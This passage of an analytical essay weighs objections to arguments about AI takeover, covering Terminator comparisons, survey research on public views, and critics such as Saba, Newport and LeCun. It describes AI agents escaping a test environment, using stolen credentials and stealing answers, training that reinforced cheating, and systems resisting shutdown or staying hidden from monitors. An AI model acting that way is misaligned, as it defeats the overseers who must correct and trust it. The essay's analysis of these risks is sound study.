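All three points have some force. The point about speed is strong against a takeover completed in an afternoon, but weaker against one that takes a year or two, which is closer to what company staff worried about in July 2026 when they wrote about automating AI research. The point about rival copies holds only if the copies don't share a fault. Copies of one model share the same training, so if it gave one a bad goal, the others probably have it too. Models from other companies would be more trustworthy helpers, unless their developers had made the same mistake.

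Lee's point about the leash has held up least well. A short leash makes an AI safer, but it requires a person to keep approving what the AI does, and companies make money by removing that requirement. When readers discussed the article on the forum Tildes, one commenter objected that companies keep promising more autonomous AI. The reader who summarised the article there liked it, but noted that it does not fully deal with human misuse or with instrumental convergence, which gives a system reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. As for geniuses, they explain their work when they want others to understand it, but a system with something to hide might give a fluent, false explanation.

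Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide halt, warned in 2007 against what he called generalising from fictional evidence. Events in a film are invented rather than observed, so they should count for nothing when we estimate what real machines will do. People who cite *The Terminator* as a reason to be afraid make this mistake. Jacob Coxon came close to it when he told an interviewer that AI development did not look that different from the film.

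Critics make this mistake too when they argue that the danger must be silly because the film is. The plausibility of a plot is not evidence of either danger or safety. Fiction can also give false comfort. In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends an assassin into the past because the human resistance has already beaten it. Confidence that somebody will find the off switch in time may come from films rather than from engineering. Films are also easy to misremember. Krikke writes that the computer in *WarGames* proceeds toward nuclear war because its model treats mutual annihilation as "the only winning move". In the film, it concludes that the only winning move is not to play and calls off the attack, though neither ending is evidence of what a real system would do.

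### A machine that wakes up and hates us

Other critics think the warnings take from fiction the assumption that machines would want to dominate. They argue that takeover requires this desire, which humans have because evolution favoured ancestors who had it, whereas engineers build AI to perform tasks. They conclude that AI, with no will of its own, has no motive to take over and will not do so.

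Krikke clearly lays out a chain of assumptions that people leave unstated: intelligence brings the ability to form goals, goals bring agency, agency brings will, and will makes domination possible. He blames these assumptions on a Western philosophical tradition in which intelligence belongs to an individual mind. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and when AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that no expert had expected, commentators spoke of creativity and intuition. In Krikke's view, both programs were only searching an enormous space of moves for ones that scored well, and he says the same of recent models that seem to deceive the people testing them.

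Some academic writing does make the assumption he describes. For *AI going rogue?*, a review of work on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) selected 81 papers from 233 results in two databases of peer-reviewed research. They found that human-like and speculative ideas of AI prevailed. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Another divided the future into the time before and after machines become self-conscious.

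The critics are right about papers like these. But Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, which they acknowledge make up most of the debate, so their review doesn't show how often the argument takes this form elsewhere. The version based on instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to become conscious or hate people. Breaking the *Terminator* story into its parts shows how much of the fiction that version does require. Most of the plot comes from the first film, and *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet attacked when its operators tried to shut it down.

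| Element of the films | Does the technical argument need it? |
|---|---|
| The military lets a computer network run its weapons | Partly. The system needs some access to the world, but not to weapons |
| The network's intelligence leaps far ahead all at once | No, though a fast rise would leave people less time |
| It becomes self-aware | No |
| It sees all people as a threat | Partly. People must be in the way of its goal, but it need not fear or hate them |
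| It attacks when its operators try to shut it down | Partly. It must resist correction, but it could do so without violence |
| It is a single mind | No. Many copies or several systems would do |
| It builds killer robots | No |
| It sends an assassin back in time | No |

Vance ruled out terminators, the seizure of nuclear weapons and robots that go around killing people. Even if he is right, people could still lose control of AI, because the argument for that risk does not depend on any of these scenarios.

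In reply, Krikke accepts that when safety researchers say a model "seeks power", they do not mean that it has a will. He complains that other people see a model score well by some unexpected trick and conclude that it wants power. That is a fair complaint about how people talk, but it does little to reduce the danger. If a system disables its off switch because doing so scores well, its operators can no longer use the switch, whether or not the system "wanted" anything.

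His chess example is more helpful to the critics. Deep Blue searched for winning moves and never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could only move pieces. That limit was the main reason it was safe, and it doesn't apply to an agent with a command line, which can take many more actions, including some that affect the people and computers that supervise it. Krikke himself remarks that the domain "now extends beyond a game board into the real world", but he thinks this change only makes us more tempted to see a mind where there is none.

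The remaining question is whether training produces systems that pursue a goal over long periods and across many situations. Such systems would be more dangerous than one that optimises only within a short task, which has little reason to influence what happens after the task ends. We have to test models to find out, because we can't learn the answer from the films or the history of philosophy. Krikke himself wants outside safety audits, reports on large training runs and legal liability for developers, as do many people who fear a takeover.

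### A story with no account of how

The most demanding critics ask how an AI takeover would happen. An engineer giving a serious warning about a bridge names the part that will fail and the load that will break it. If people who warn about AI can say only that a superintelligence would somehow prevail, critics have nothing to check and may fairly call the warning a story. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who complained of people who begin an argument with an "if" and soon treat the imagined technology as though it already existed.

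The computer scientist Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, goes further and argues that for language models there cannot be a mechanism. He wrote after the release of GPT-4, whose abilities he called a monumental achievement, so he was not dismissing the technology. His argument runs:

1. To set out to cause harm, a system has to make a plan for reaching that goal.
2. The plan consists of smaller goals that the system must reach in order.
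3. Before it moves to the next one, it has to know that it has reached the last.
4. To know that, it has to tell what is now true that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot tell what is true from what is not.

The conclusion is that a language model cannot carry out a harmful plan. The fifth premise rests on Saba's view that such models only compute statistics over text and have none of the beliefs, desires and intentions that a person acts on. This is a much better argument than a comparison with Skynet, because it identifies a specific ability that a dangerous system would need and explains why fluent writing does not show that a model has it.

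If the argument were right, models could not carry out helpful plans either, because they could never tell whether they had finished a step. Yet agents do finish work that takes many steps. They don't need a general grasp of truth to do this, only feedback that is right often enough. An agent that writes a program runs it and reads the error messages, and an agent that enters a password can see whether the next page loads. Saba was describing a "passive" model, one that takes in text and produces more of it, and developers have since connected models to tools that supply this feedback. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, the models got out of their test environment, then used stolen credentials, then took the answers, and each step depended on the one before it.

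A more modest version of Saba's point holds, because poor judgement does limit how long a plan can be. A system that judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 20-step plan only about 36 percent of the time. We need measurements to know where the limit lies and how fast it is changing.

The first premise is also flawed because it assumes the system's goal is to cause harm, while in the argument for worry, harm is usually a side effect of some other goal. Saba excludes such cases by defining a thing as dangerous only if it can decide on a harmful aim. Anything else, like a hurricane, merely causes damage. By that definition, an AI that locked engineers out of a power grid to finish an unrelated task would not be dangerous, even if people lost electricity as a result.

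Describing how a takeover would happen creates another difficulty, because every added step is another chance to fail. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that one failure anywhere would prevent the disaster (quoted by Yampolskiy). Suppose an agent must copy itself to outside machines, avoid detection, obtain money, use it to gain control of important infrastructure, and then defeat every attempt to remove it. If each step has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Most listeners who found every step likely would expect a higher figure. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11 percent.

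This counts heavily against anyone who predicts that particular story or prepares only for it, but much less against someone who offers it as an example. An agent that cannot earn money might steal it or talk someone into helping for free. If five independent routes led to the same result and each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 41 percent. Yampolskiy makes the strongest form of this reply, writing that there are infinitely many pathways to a dangerous AI, including mistakes in design, data and safety mechanisms. He thinks the hardest pathway to deny is that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose.

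However, having many pathways does not by itself make takeover likely, because they may all depend on the same condition. Suppose that every pathway requires an AI that is both highly capable and badly misaligned, that the chance of anyone building one is 20 percent, and that each of the five pathways would then have a generous 50 percent chance of succeeding. If such an AI were built, at least one pathway would succeed about 97 percent of the time, but the overall chance of takeover would still be only about 19 percent, and adding more pathways could never raise it above 20 percent.

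So doubts about the shared steps weaken the warnings much more than doubts about exactly how an AI would get money or infrastructure. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes one of these steps, claiming that superintelligence is out of reach. Another step, training going wrong by accident, is unnecessary if a malicious builder designs the system to be dangerous, but the system must still be capable enough to win. AI could also gain control without a misaligned goal or a fight if people slowly handed decisions over to it.

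Researchers can therefore partly meet the demand for a mechanism. They can describe how training goes wrong and why a system might resist correction, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a real case of agents getting past barriers. The account is weakest in explaining how a system that has hijacked some computers would gain decisive power over governments and armies. People who warn of takeover often say that we cannot predict how a superior opponent will win. That is reasonable if we already know that the opponent is superior at the contest in question, but it is not evidence of that superiority.

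### How often experts make the argument

Vance and Krikke addressed the general public. People who discuss AI at length seem to argue differently. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many of the best-known people on both sides of the debate. They used two language models to separately break down what guests said into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third to compare and combine the results.

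In the September 2026 revision of the study, 101 chains support an optimistic view of existential risk. Only two, from two speakers, trace the fear to fiction and culture, on the grounds that a century of stories about robot takeover has taught people to see it as the natural course of events. The argument in another six is that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. In two, the objection is that predictions of doom rely on unknown mechanisms or on intentions that machines cannot have, and in one, such predictions are compared to a new religion. The most common argument, made in ten chains, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

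Pessimists rarely describe AI takeover the way films do. Of 115 pessimistic chains, four describe a hostile uprising like those in Skynet or Frankenstein stories, while 14 describe a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for people. A critic who refutes the Skynet scenario therefore answers a view that some guests hold, but not the more common one. When Truong and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the point where the two first diverged, about 40 percent of those points concerned cause and effect, and another 26 percent were competing forecasts. Much of the dispute was over whether people can design AI to behave as they intend or whether it will develop properties that nobody planned.

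These counts depend on how language models sorted the arguments, and a chain filed under another heading may still contain a passing joke about robots. The guests are also an unusual group, mostly academics and technology executives, with two or three hours to explain their views. Politicians who have only half a minute to speak may mention Skynet far more often than 2 percent of the time.

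## What science fiction does to people's view of AI

Vance said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, implying that films have frightened people into worrying about AI. Others claim the opposite, that a real danger sounds silly once it reminds listeners of a film. Each may be true of different people. Researchers have tested the first claim more, and much of their evidence comes from the related subject of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

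### Killer robots by another name

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots". Critics accused the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public, but that is true only if the phrase scares people more than military wording does. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. For each of two questions, half the respondents read military wording such as "autonomous weapons", and the other half read "lethal robots" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 percent of the whole sample opposed them strongly.

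With 500 people in each half, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect. She would probably have noticed a large one, unless the phrase frightened some people and amused just as many others. A reader of the blog worried that a comic-book label might make the issue easier to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had tested for both fright and amusement and had found neither. But her questions measured whether people opposed the weapons, and people could oppose them without taking the issue very seriously.

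Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested the effect of the films themselves in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for Good Authority, a politics site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about films makes people fearful, the first half should have opposed the weapons more. Across the whole sample they did not, and the "killer robots" label again had no significant effect.

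Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is weak evidence that films cause opposition, since films may make people fearful, fearful people may like such films, or some other trait may lead to both. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers chose the order, but it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are larger.

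In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Carpenter reported that neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being reminded of such films made a significant difference to people's views. Her survey resembles the one in the 2018 paper so closely that both accounts probably rest on the same answers, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence.

Most opponents of autonomous weapons who explained their view gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to answer for mistakes. Few mentioned science fiction. It may still have influenced them, since people don't always know what has shaped their views. But according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?*, opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who seem unlikely to be the people most easily scared by films. In surveys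 on some other technologies, including AI in general, people who watched more science fiction viewed the technology more favourably.

These results apply only partly to AI takeover. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons on the moral principle that no machine should decide to kill, even one that always obeys its commander. Worry about losing control of AI depends more on what people expect machines to do, and films might change that expectation more easily than they change a moral principle.

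### What viewers take from a story

A whole story may affect people's views more than a label does. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, with 272, 406 and 293 people. In the first, as they explain in *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism* in The Critical Flame, one group read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games*, a series about young people who rebel against a cruel government, and then watched scenes from the film. A second group did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series. A control group answered the questions without seeing either.

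All participants rated how justifiable various actions would be against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average ratings below cover the 550 people across all three experiments who saw *The Hunger Games* or were in a control group.

| Action | Control group | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
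| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

In the third experiment, another group read about real protests in Thailand and watched footage of them. This group rated violent protest at 23, compared with 30 among those who had seen *The Hunger Games*, so the fictional rebellion influenced people more than the real one. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which look only for differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier for a result to count as significant. The combined result for armed rebellion would also be significant under a stricter two-tailed test.

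Yet trust in politicians did not fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 39 among those who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 37 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be chance. This contradicts the conventional wisdom about dystopian fiction, and Jones and Paris conclude that fiction's effects may not be what they seem. Viewers appear to have been influenced by what the heroes did, without deciding that their own politicians were like the villains. If *The Terminator* works in the same way, its audience might become more willing to fight machines without becoming more convinced that machines will rebel. That is a guess, since neither series Jones and Paris studied is about an AI takeover.

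Films can also make machines seem less strange. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors, people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. Neither experiment fits the simple idea that frightening films make people fear the technology in them.

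### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys with fixed answers show little of how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) held long interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

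The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected. The distinction is useful because a person who can describe a robot war in detail may not expect one.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario, as when one student answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Some knew the stories only from jokes and conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it on their own. Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it has changed anyone's mind, since it may just be the quickest way to describe a robot uprising.

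Students found good futures harder to describe. Many spoke briefly of better healthcare or robots that do housework, and more than half said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures with AI, since students who thought the films were unrealistic had the same difficulty.

The students were more measured in their expectations. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerate something real. One said that the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". Several said that films need conflict to attract an audience and so are not trying to predict anything. A few found the portrayal of AI so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang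 effect.

Many students also thought that the worst scenarios could happen, at least in part, but only in 100 to 200 years. Placing a danger in the far future like this is called temporal distancing. Someone who expects machines to escape human control in 2150 can accept the warning and still see little reason to pause AI development in 2026. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September about what a group of AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

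The students may have had good reasons for choosing a distant date, but the interviewers may also have encouraged it by asking for visions of the next 50 to 100 years. The dates are also for the kind of danger shown in films, with uprisings and the collapse of civilisation. Vicsek and Pinter do not report when the students would expect something less dramatic, such as an AI agent that copies itself to other machines and keeps running after its operators try to stop it. A person could reasonably expect such an agent within a few years and a robot war only in the 22nd century. But someone who pictures loss of control only as a robot war may apply the later date to both.

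By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some found the old stories more plausible because of the speed of recent progress, while others thought that using AI showed how exaggerated the stories were. Vicsek and Pinter worry that dramatic, distant dangers draw attention away from present ones, although Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction when they tested for it in experiments.

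These 60 students were a small group of educated young people in one city, so we can't infer from their answers what share of Hungarians, let alone Americans, would say the same.

### When a warning sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter also conclude that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble the plots of films. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the interviews rather than measuring it. They asked the students about films and imagined futures, but did not show them a scientist's warning or compare reactions to warnings that did and did not resemble films. The students who reacted against science fiction were reacting to the films themselves. Since most of the 60 students saw some truth in the films, a warning's resemblance to fiction would not necessarily have led them to dismiss it.

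The campaign against autonomous weapons provides better evidence that the problem exists. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed them at key events. She had already told much of the story in *The SkyNet factor*. Scientists began to raise the alarm in about 2007, and a group of them, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, later asked established disarmament organisations for help. According to Carpenter, the organisations refused because the hype around such weapons made them fear that people would call the issue "science fiction" or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. They didn't launch a joint campaign until April 2013.

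At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner against the weapons mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in debate. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that supporters of the weapons were the ones who brought up science fiction, and that they used it to dismiss the campaign as hype, as campaigners had feared. One expert opened with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

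Carpenter was defending the campaign against its critics, and other things may have delayed it too, such as the fact that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But her account describes an effect that an opinion poll would miss, in which the organisations withheld their support for years because they expected ridicule from others, even if they were not sceptical themselves. The public opposed the weapons under either name, and delegates from 87 countries spoke at the Geneva meeting. So likeness to a film may do more harm with the people who decide which causes to take up than with the public.

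That might also apply to AI takeover. A minister could find Pachocki's account of failing monitoring convincing and still avoid the subject for fear of a Skynet headline. But the history of one weapons campaign doesn't show how often this happens with AI.

None of the studies described here directly tests whether a film comparison makes people take a warning less seriously. Carpenter's test of the "killer robots" label comes closest, but it measured opposition to a weapon, not how serious people thought the danger was. In a simple direct test, researchers could give everyone the same account of why AI is becoming harder to monitor and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would also read a critic's remark that the account sounds like *The Terminator*, another would see the person giving the warning make that comparison, and the third would read nothing about films. Everyone would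 then say how serious and how likely the danger is, and when they expect it.

The question about timing matters because a film might make people expect the danger a century later without changing how serious they think it is. Researchers would also need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent in the share who call the danger serious.

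### When people meet the argument itself

Critics such as Krikke complain that human-sounding language, like saying that a model "wants" power, misleads people about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. In one version of a passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

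The choice of words had little immediate effect. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures of opinion, including who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether it will replace human workers. When they combined the results for both kinds of technology, the evidence for 12 measures favoured no meaningful difference between wordings, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results on loss of control were also inconclusive. Years of repeated exposure could have effects that one reading does not.

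A further 97 of the 815 read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, which contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news report about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an account of test scenarios in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the answers about AI's effect on society fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change, and the answers about safety testing 37 times better. The evidence was inconclusive on whether views about loss of control had changed.

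A single short session of reading about the dangers of AI can change some opinions, but perhaps not the one that matters most here. The result for society is more trustworthy because people answered the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, the second set of questions differed from the first, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so part of any change might come from the questions. The "Doomsday" analysis also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the reading from the effect of taking part in the study.

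On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 180 people came and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

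Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

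These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll that used the same wording. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares also helped write up the results of his own talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible pressure. Their figures show that an argument can change the views of interested newcomers for at least an evening, but that most people in such an audience don't change their views.

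Neither study compared an argument with a film, but they suggest that imagery isn't the only way to change people's minds. Hou and colleagues think that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their study supports this only loosely, because the "Doomsday" text gave readers new facts and new fears together, while the other groups read neutral explanations.

### Whether to mention *The Terminator*

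Some people would rather keep films out of discussions about AI. The scholar Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI, because they influence decisions about how such systems should work. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign against autonomous weapons, said that the campaign told reporters in its first press release, "we're not talking about the Terminator". The campaign chose a friendly robot as its mascot and insisted that it objected only to arming robots.

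The journalist Matthew Yglesias took the other side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring. An obvious advantage of such an analogy is that listeners already know the idea of a machine that its makers can't switch off, even if they have never heard of alignment. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* similarly defends using the *Terminator* image in debates about autonomous weapons, citing research that found it a good way to engage people with policy. Getting people's attention doesn't mean they will agree, however. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had always valued the phrase "killer robots" mainly as a way to interest the media, and it seems to have worked for that purpose.

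Yglesias's readers responded to the comparison in different ways. One said the real revelation had been a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI turns all matter into paper clips. Another proposed an international treaty to ban superhuman AI, an idea taken from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a "Turing Registry" polices advanced machines. A third wanted to spend the money on nearer dangers such as self-driving cars. Another had asked a chatbot to assess the films and received the familiar objection that science fiction is no basis for judging the risks. We can't infer the general public's views from a handful of subscribers' comments, but they do show that a film can prompt discussion of policy as well as shut it down.

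Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, recommended something in between. He thought campaigners should bring up science fiction and then move on to the real world, because it would be "the elephant in the room" if they never mentioned it. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches, though none of these studies compared them. The surveys on autonomous weapons give little reason to think that a brief mention will terrify or amuse most people, and critics will probably bring up Skynet anyway.

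The interviews in Budapest suggest that people who hear only that AI is like *The Terminator* may accept the comparison but place the danger in the 22nd century. A speaker who uses the comparison should say which part applies, such as a system that resists when its operators try to shut it down, and give a date for the danger.

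## The objection that present AI systems are too narrow to take over

Some critics accept that a capable enough AI system could be dangerous but doubt that one exists or will soon. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A year later the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running review at Stanford University, reported "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

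Russell answered both in 2019. He complained that the Stanford panel gave no argument or evidence that superhuman machines were impossible. He replied to Ng's Mars comparison that nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on ever more capable AI. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Still, Ng's remark reasonably described AI in 2015, when the best systems labelled photographs and played old video games.

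The argument behind such remarks has four steps:

1. To take over, an AI system would have to be general, autonomous and reliable.
2. Present systems are not.
3. Nothing that developers are now doing will produce such a system soon.
4. So there is no reason to act yet.

The fourth step follows from the first three only with the further premise that people can wait until such a system is close and still prepare in time.

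### What "narrow" can mean

Critics use "narrow" for at least four different shortcomings. A system may lack breadth (the range of tasks it can do), autonomy (the ability to work for long without a person approving each step), reliability (getting things right nearly every time), or goals of its own.

| | Go program | Chatbot | Long-running coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game | Most topics, but only in conversation | Much of what a person can do through a computer |
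| Autonomy | Chooses its own moves, but only on the board | Replies, then waits | Works for hours or days between instructions |
| Reliability | Very high | Good on average, with confident errors | Uneven, but it can test its work and fix mistakes |
| Goals of its own | None | No lasting aim that anyone has demonstrated | Disputed, though it can adopt intermediate aims that nobody gave it |

A superhuman Go program can only play Go, and although it usually plays well, it has weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against such a program by steering it into positions that it evaluated incorrectly. Human amateurs can beat this opponent.

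In an older Big Think talk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used Go to argue that greater skill doesn't make a machine more ambitious. He said that no machine could play Go in 1970 and that machines now beat the best humans, yet they still have no desire for actual territory. He is right about Go programs, but like Deep Blue they can act only on a board, so they provide little evidence about an agent that can run code.

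"Goals of its own" is also ambiguous. It can mean a final aim, such as power for its own sake, which nobody has shown in a present system. It can also mean an intermediate aim that a system adopts while pursuing its assigned task. The argument from instrumental convergence depends only on intermediate aims.

The first premise requires too much breadth if "general" means good at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet they survive only because people allow it. A system that excelled at hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if it could not do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

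How reliable a system needs to be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. If an attempt to break into a computer works only 2 percent of the time, a hundred independent attempts have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But if an agent is trying to stay hidden, and each action carries a 2 percent chance of exposing it, it has only about a 13 percent chance of getting through a hundred actions unnoticed. Unreliability therefore protects people much better against a long secret plan than against a break-in, provided that somebody is watching for the mistakes.

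### Newport, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor

*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) defends the second and third steps. Newport wrote it the day after Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic staff said publicly that AI could kill everyone. He replies that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Some companies expect their models to invent the missing pieces. Newport calls this expectation a "rhetorical crutch" that reworks I. J. Good's idea from the 1960s and lets people discuss such scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

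In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport explains why agents misbehave. A program called a harness repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and sends back the result. The model has learned to produce text that resembles its training text, so its suggestions are plausible but may not be acceptable. A chatbot might only invent a quotation, but an agent's harness acts on what the model suggests. A junior engineer told to break into a test server would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose, but a model may propose the theft because it reads like a clever solution. Newport compares running such an agent unsupervised to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and says you wouldn't call the dog rogue if it damaged your neighbours' cars.

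Newport's account explains well how an agent can do harm without malice, but the argument for worry never depended on malice. A reader of his blog pointed out that he had more or less described the paper-clip thought experiment, in which a machine does what its makers asked and ignores everything they forgot to mention.

Newport also treats post-training as a crude correction to the model's tone and manners, which leaves out much of what reinforcement learning does. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and found that elaborate cheating became more common during the run and that training then reinforced it (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). A model that learns to cheat because cheating scores well has a more systematic fault than one that merely produces plausible text.

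Newport offers Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, as proof that powerful AI need not behave this way. None of them has ever gone beyond its task, but all three are confined to a limited domain, as Deep Blue was. Newport is in effect recommending that companies keep AI narrow, while they are making it more general. Another reader observed that AlphaFold's developer belongs to Alphabet, and that Elon Musk controls both Tesla and a company that builds language models. Both firms could easily use the older planning methods if those worked better for general tasks.

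Yann LeCun objects to the design of language models more than to their size. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and choose among them. Language models learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what a child learns by watching and touching things. In 2024 he wrote that before working urgently on how to control superhuman AI, we need at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

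LeCun has also argued that small errors at each step add up, so a long answer almost certainly goes wrong. As with Saba's argument about plans, much depends on whether the system can undo its mistakes. A system with a 1 percent error rate per step has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 steps, but a 61 percent chance if it repairs nine errors out of ten. Coding agents can repair many of their errors, which is one reason they can now work for days. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. It also concerns which design will succeed, since LeCun himself is trying to build human-level AI.

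*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most developed version of the objection. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. They think slow adoption also limits the danger from misaligned systems, since an organisation will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones.

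The thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on AI being weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, calls it strange that people came to accept the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model doesn't refute it. Evidence against the thesis would have to show AI having large effects without first going through slow adoption.

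Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that people who want to misuse AI can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt it (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, May 2026). They had human attackers in mind, but the same point applies to an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems, because it doesn't need anyone to give it access.

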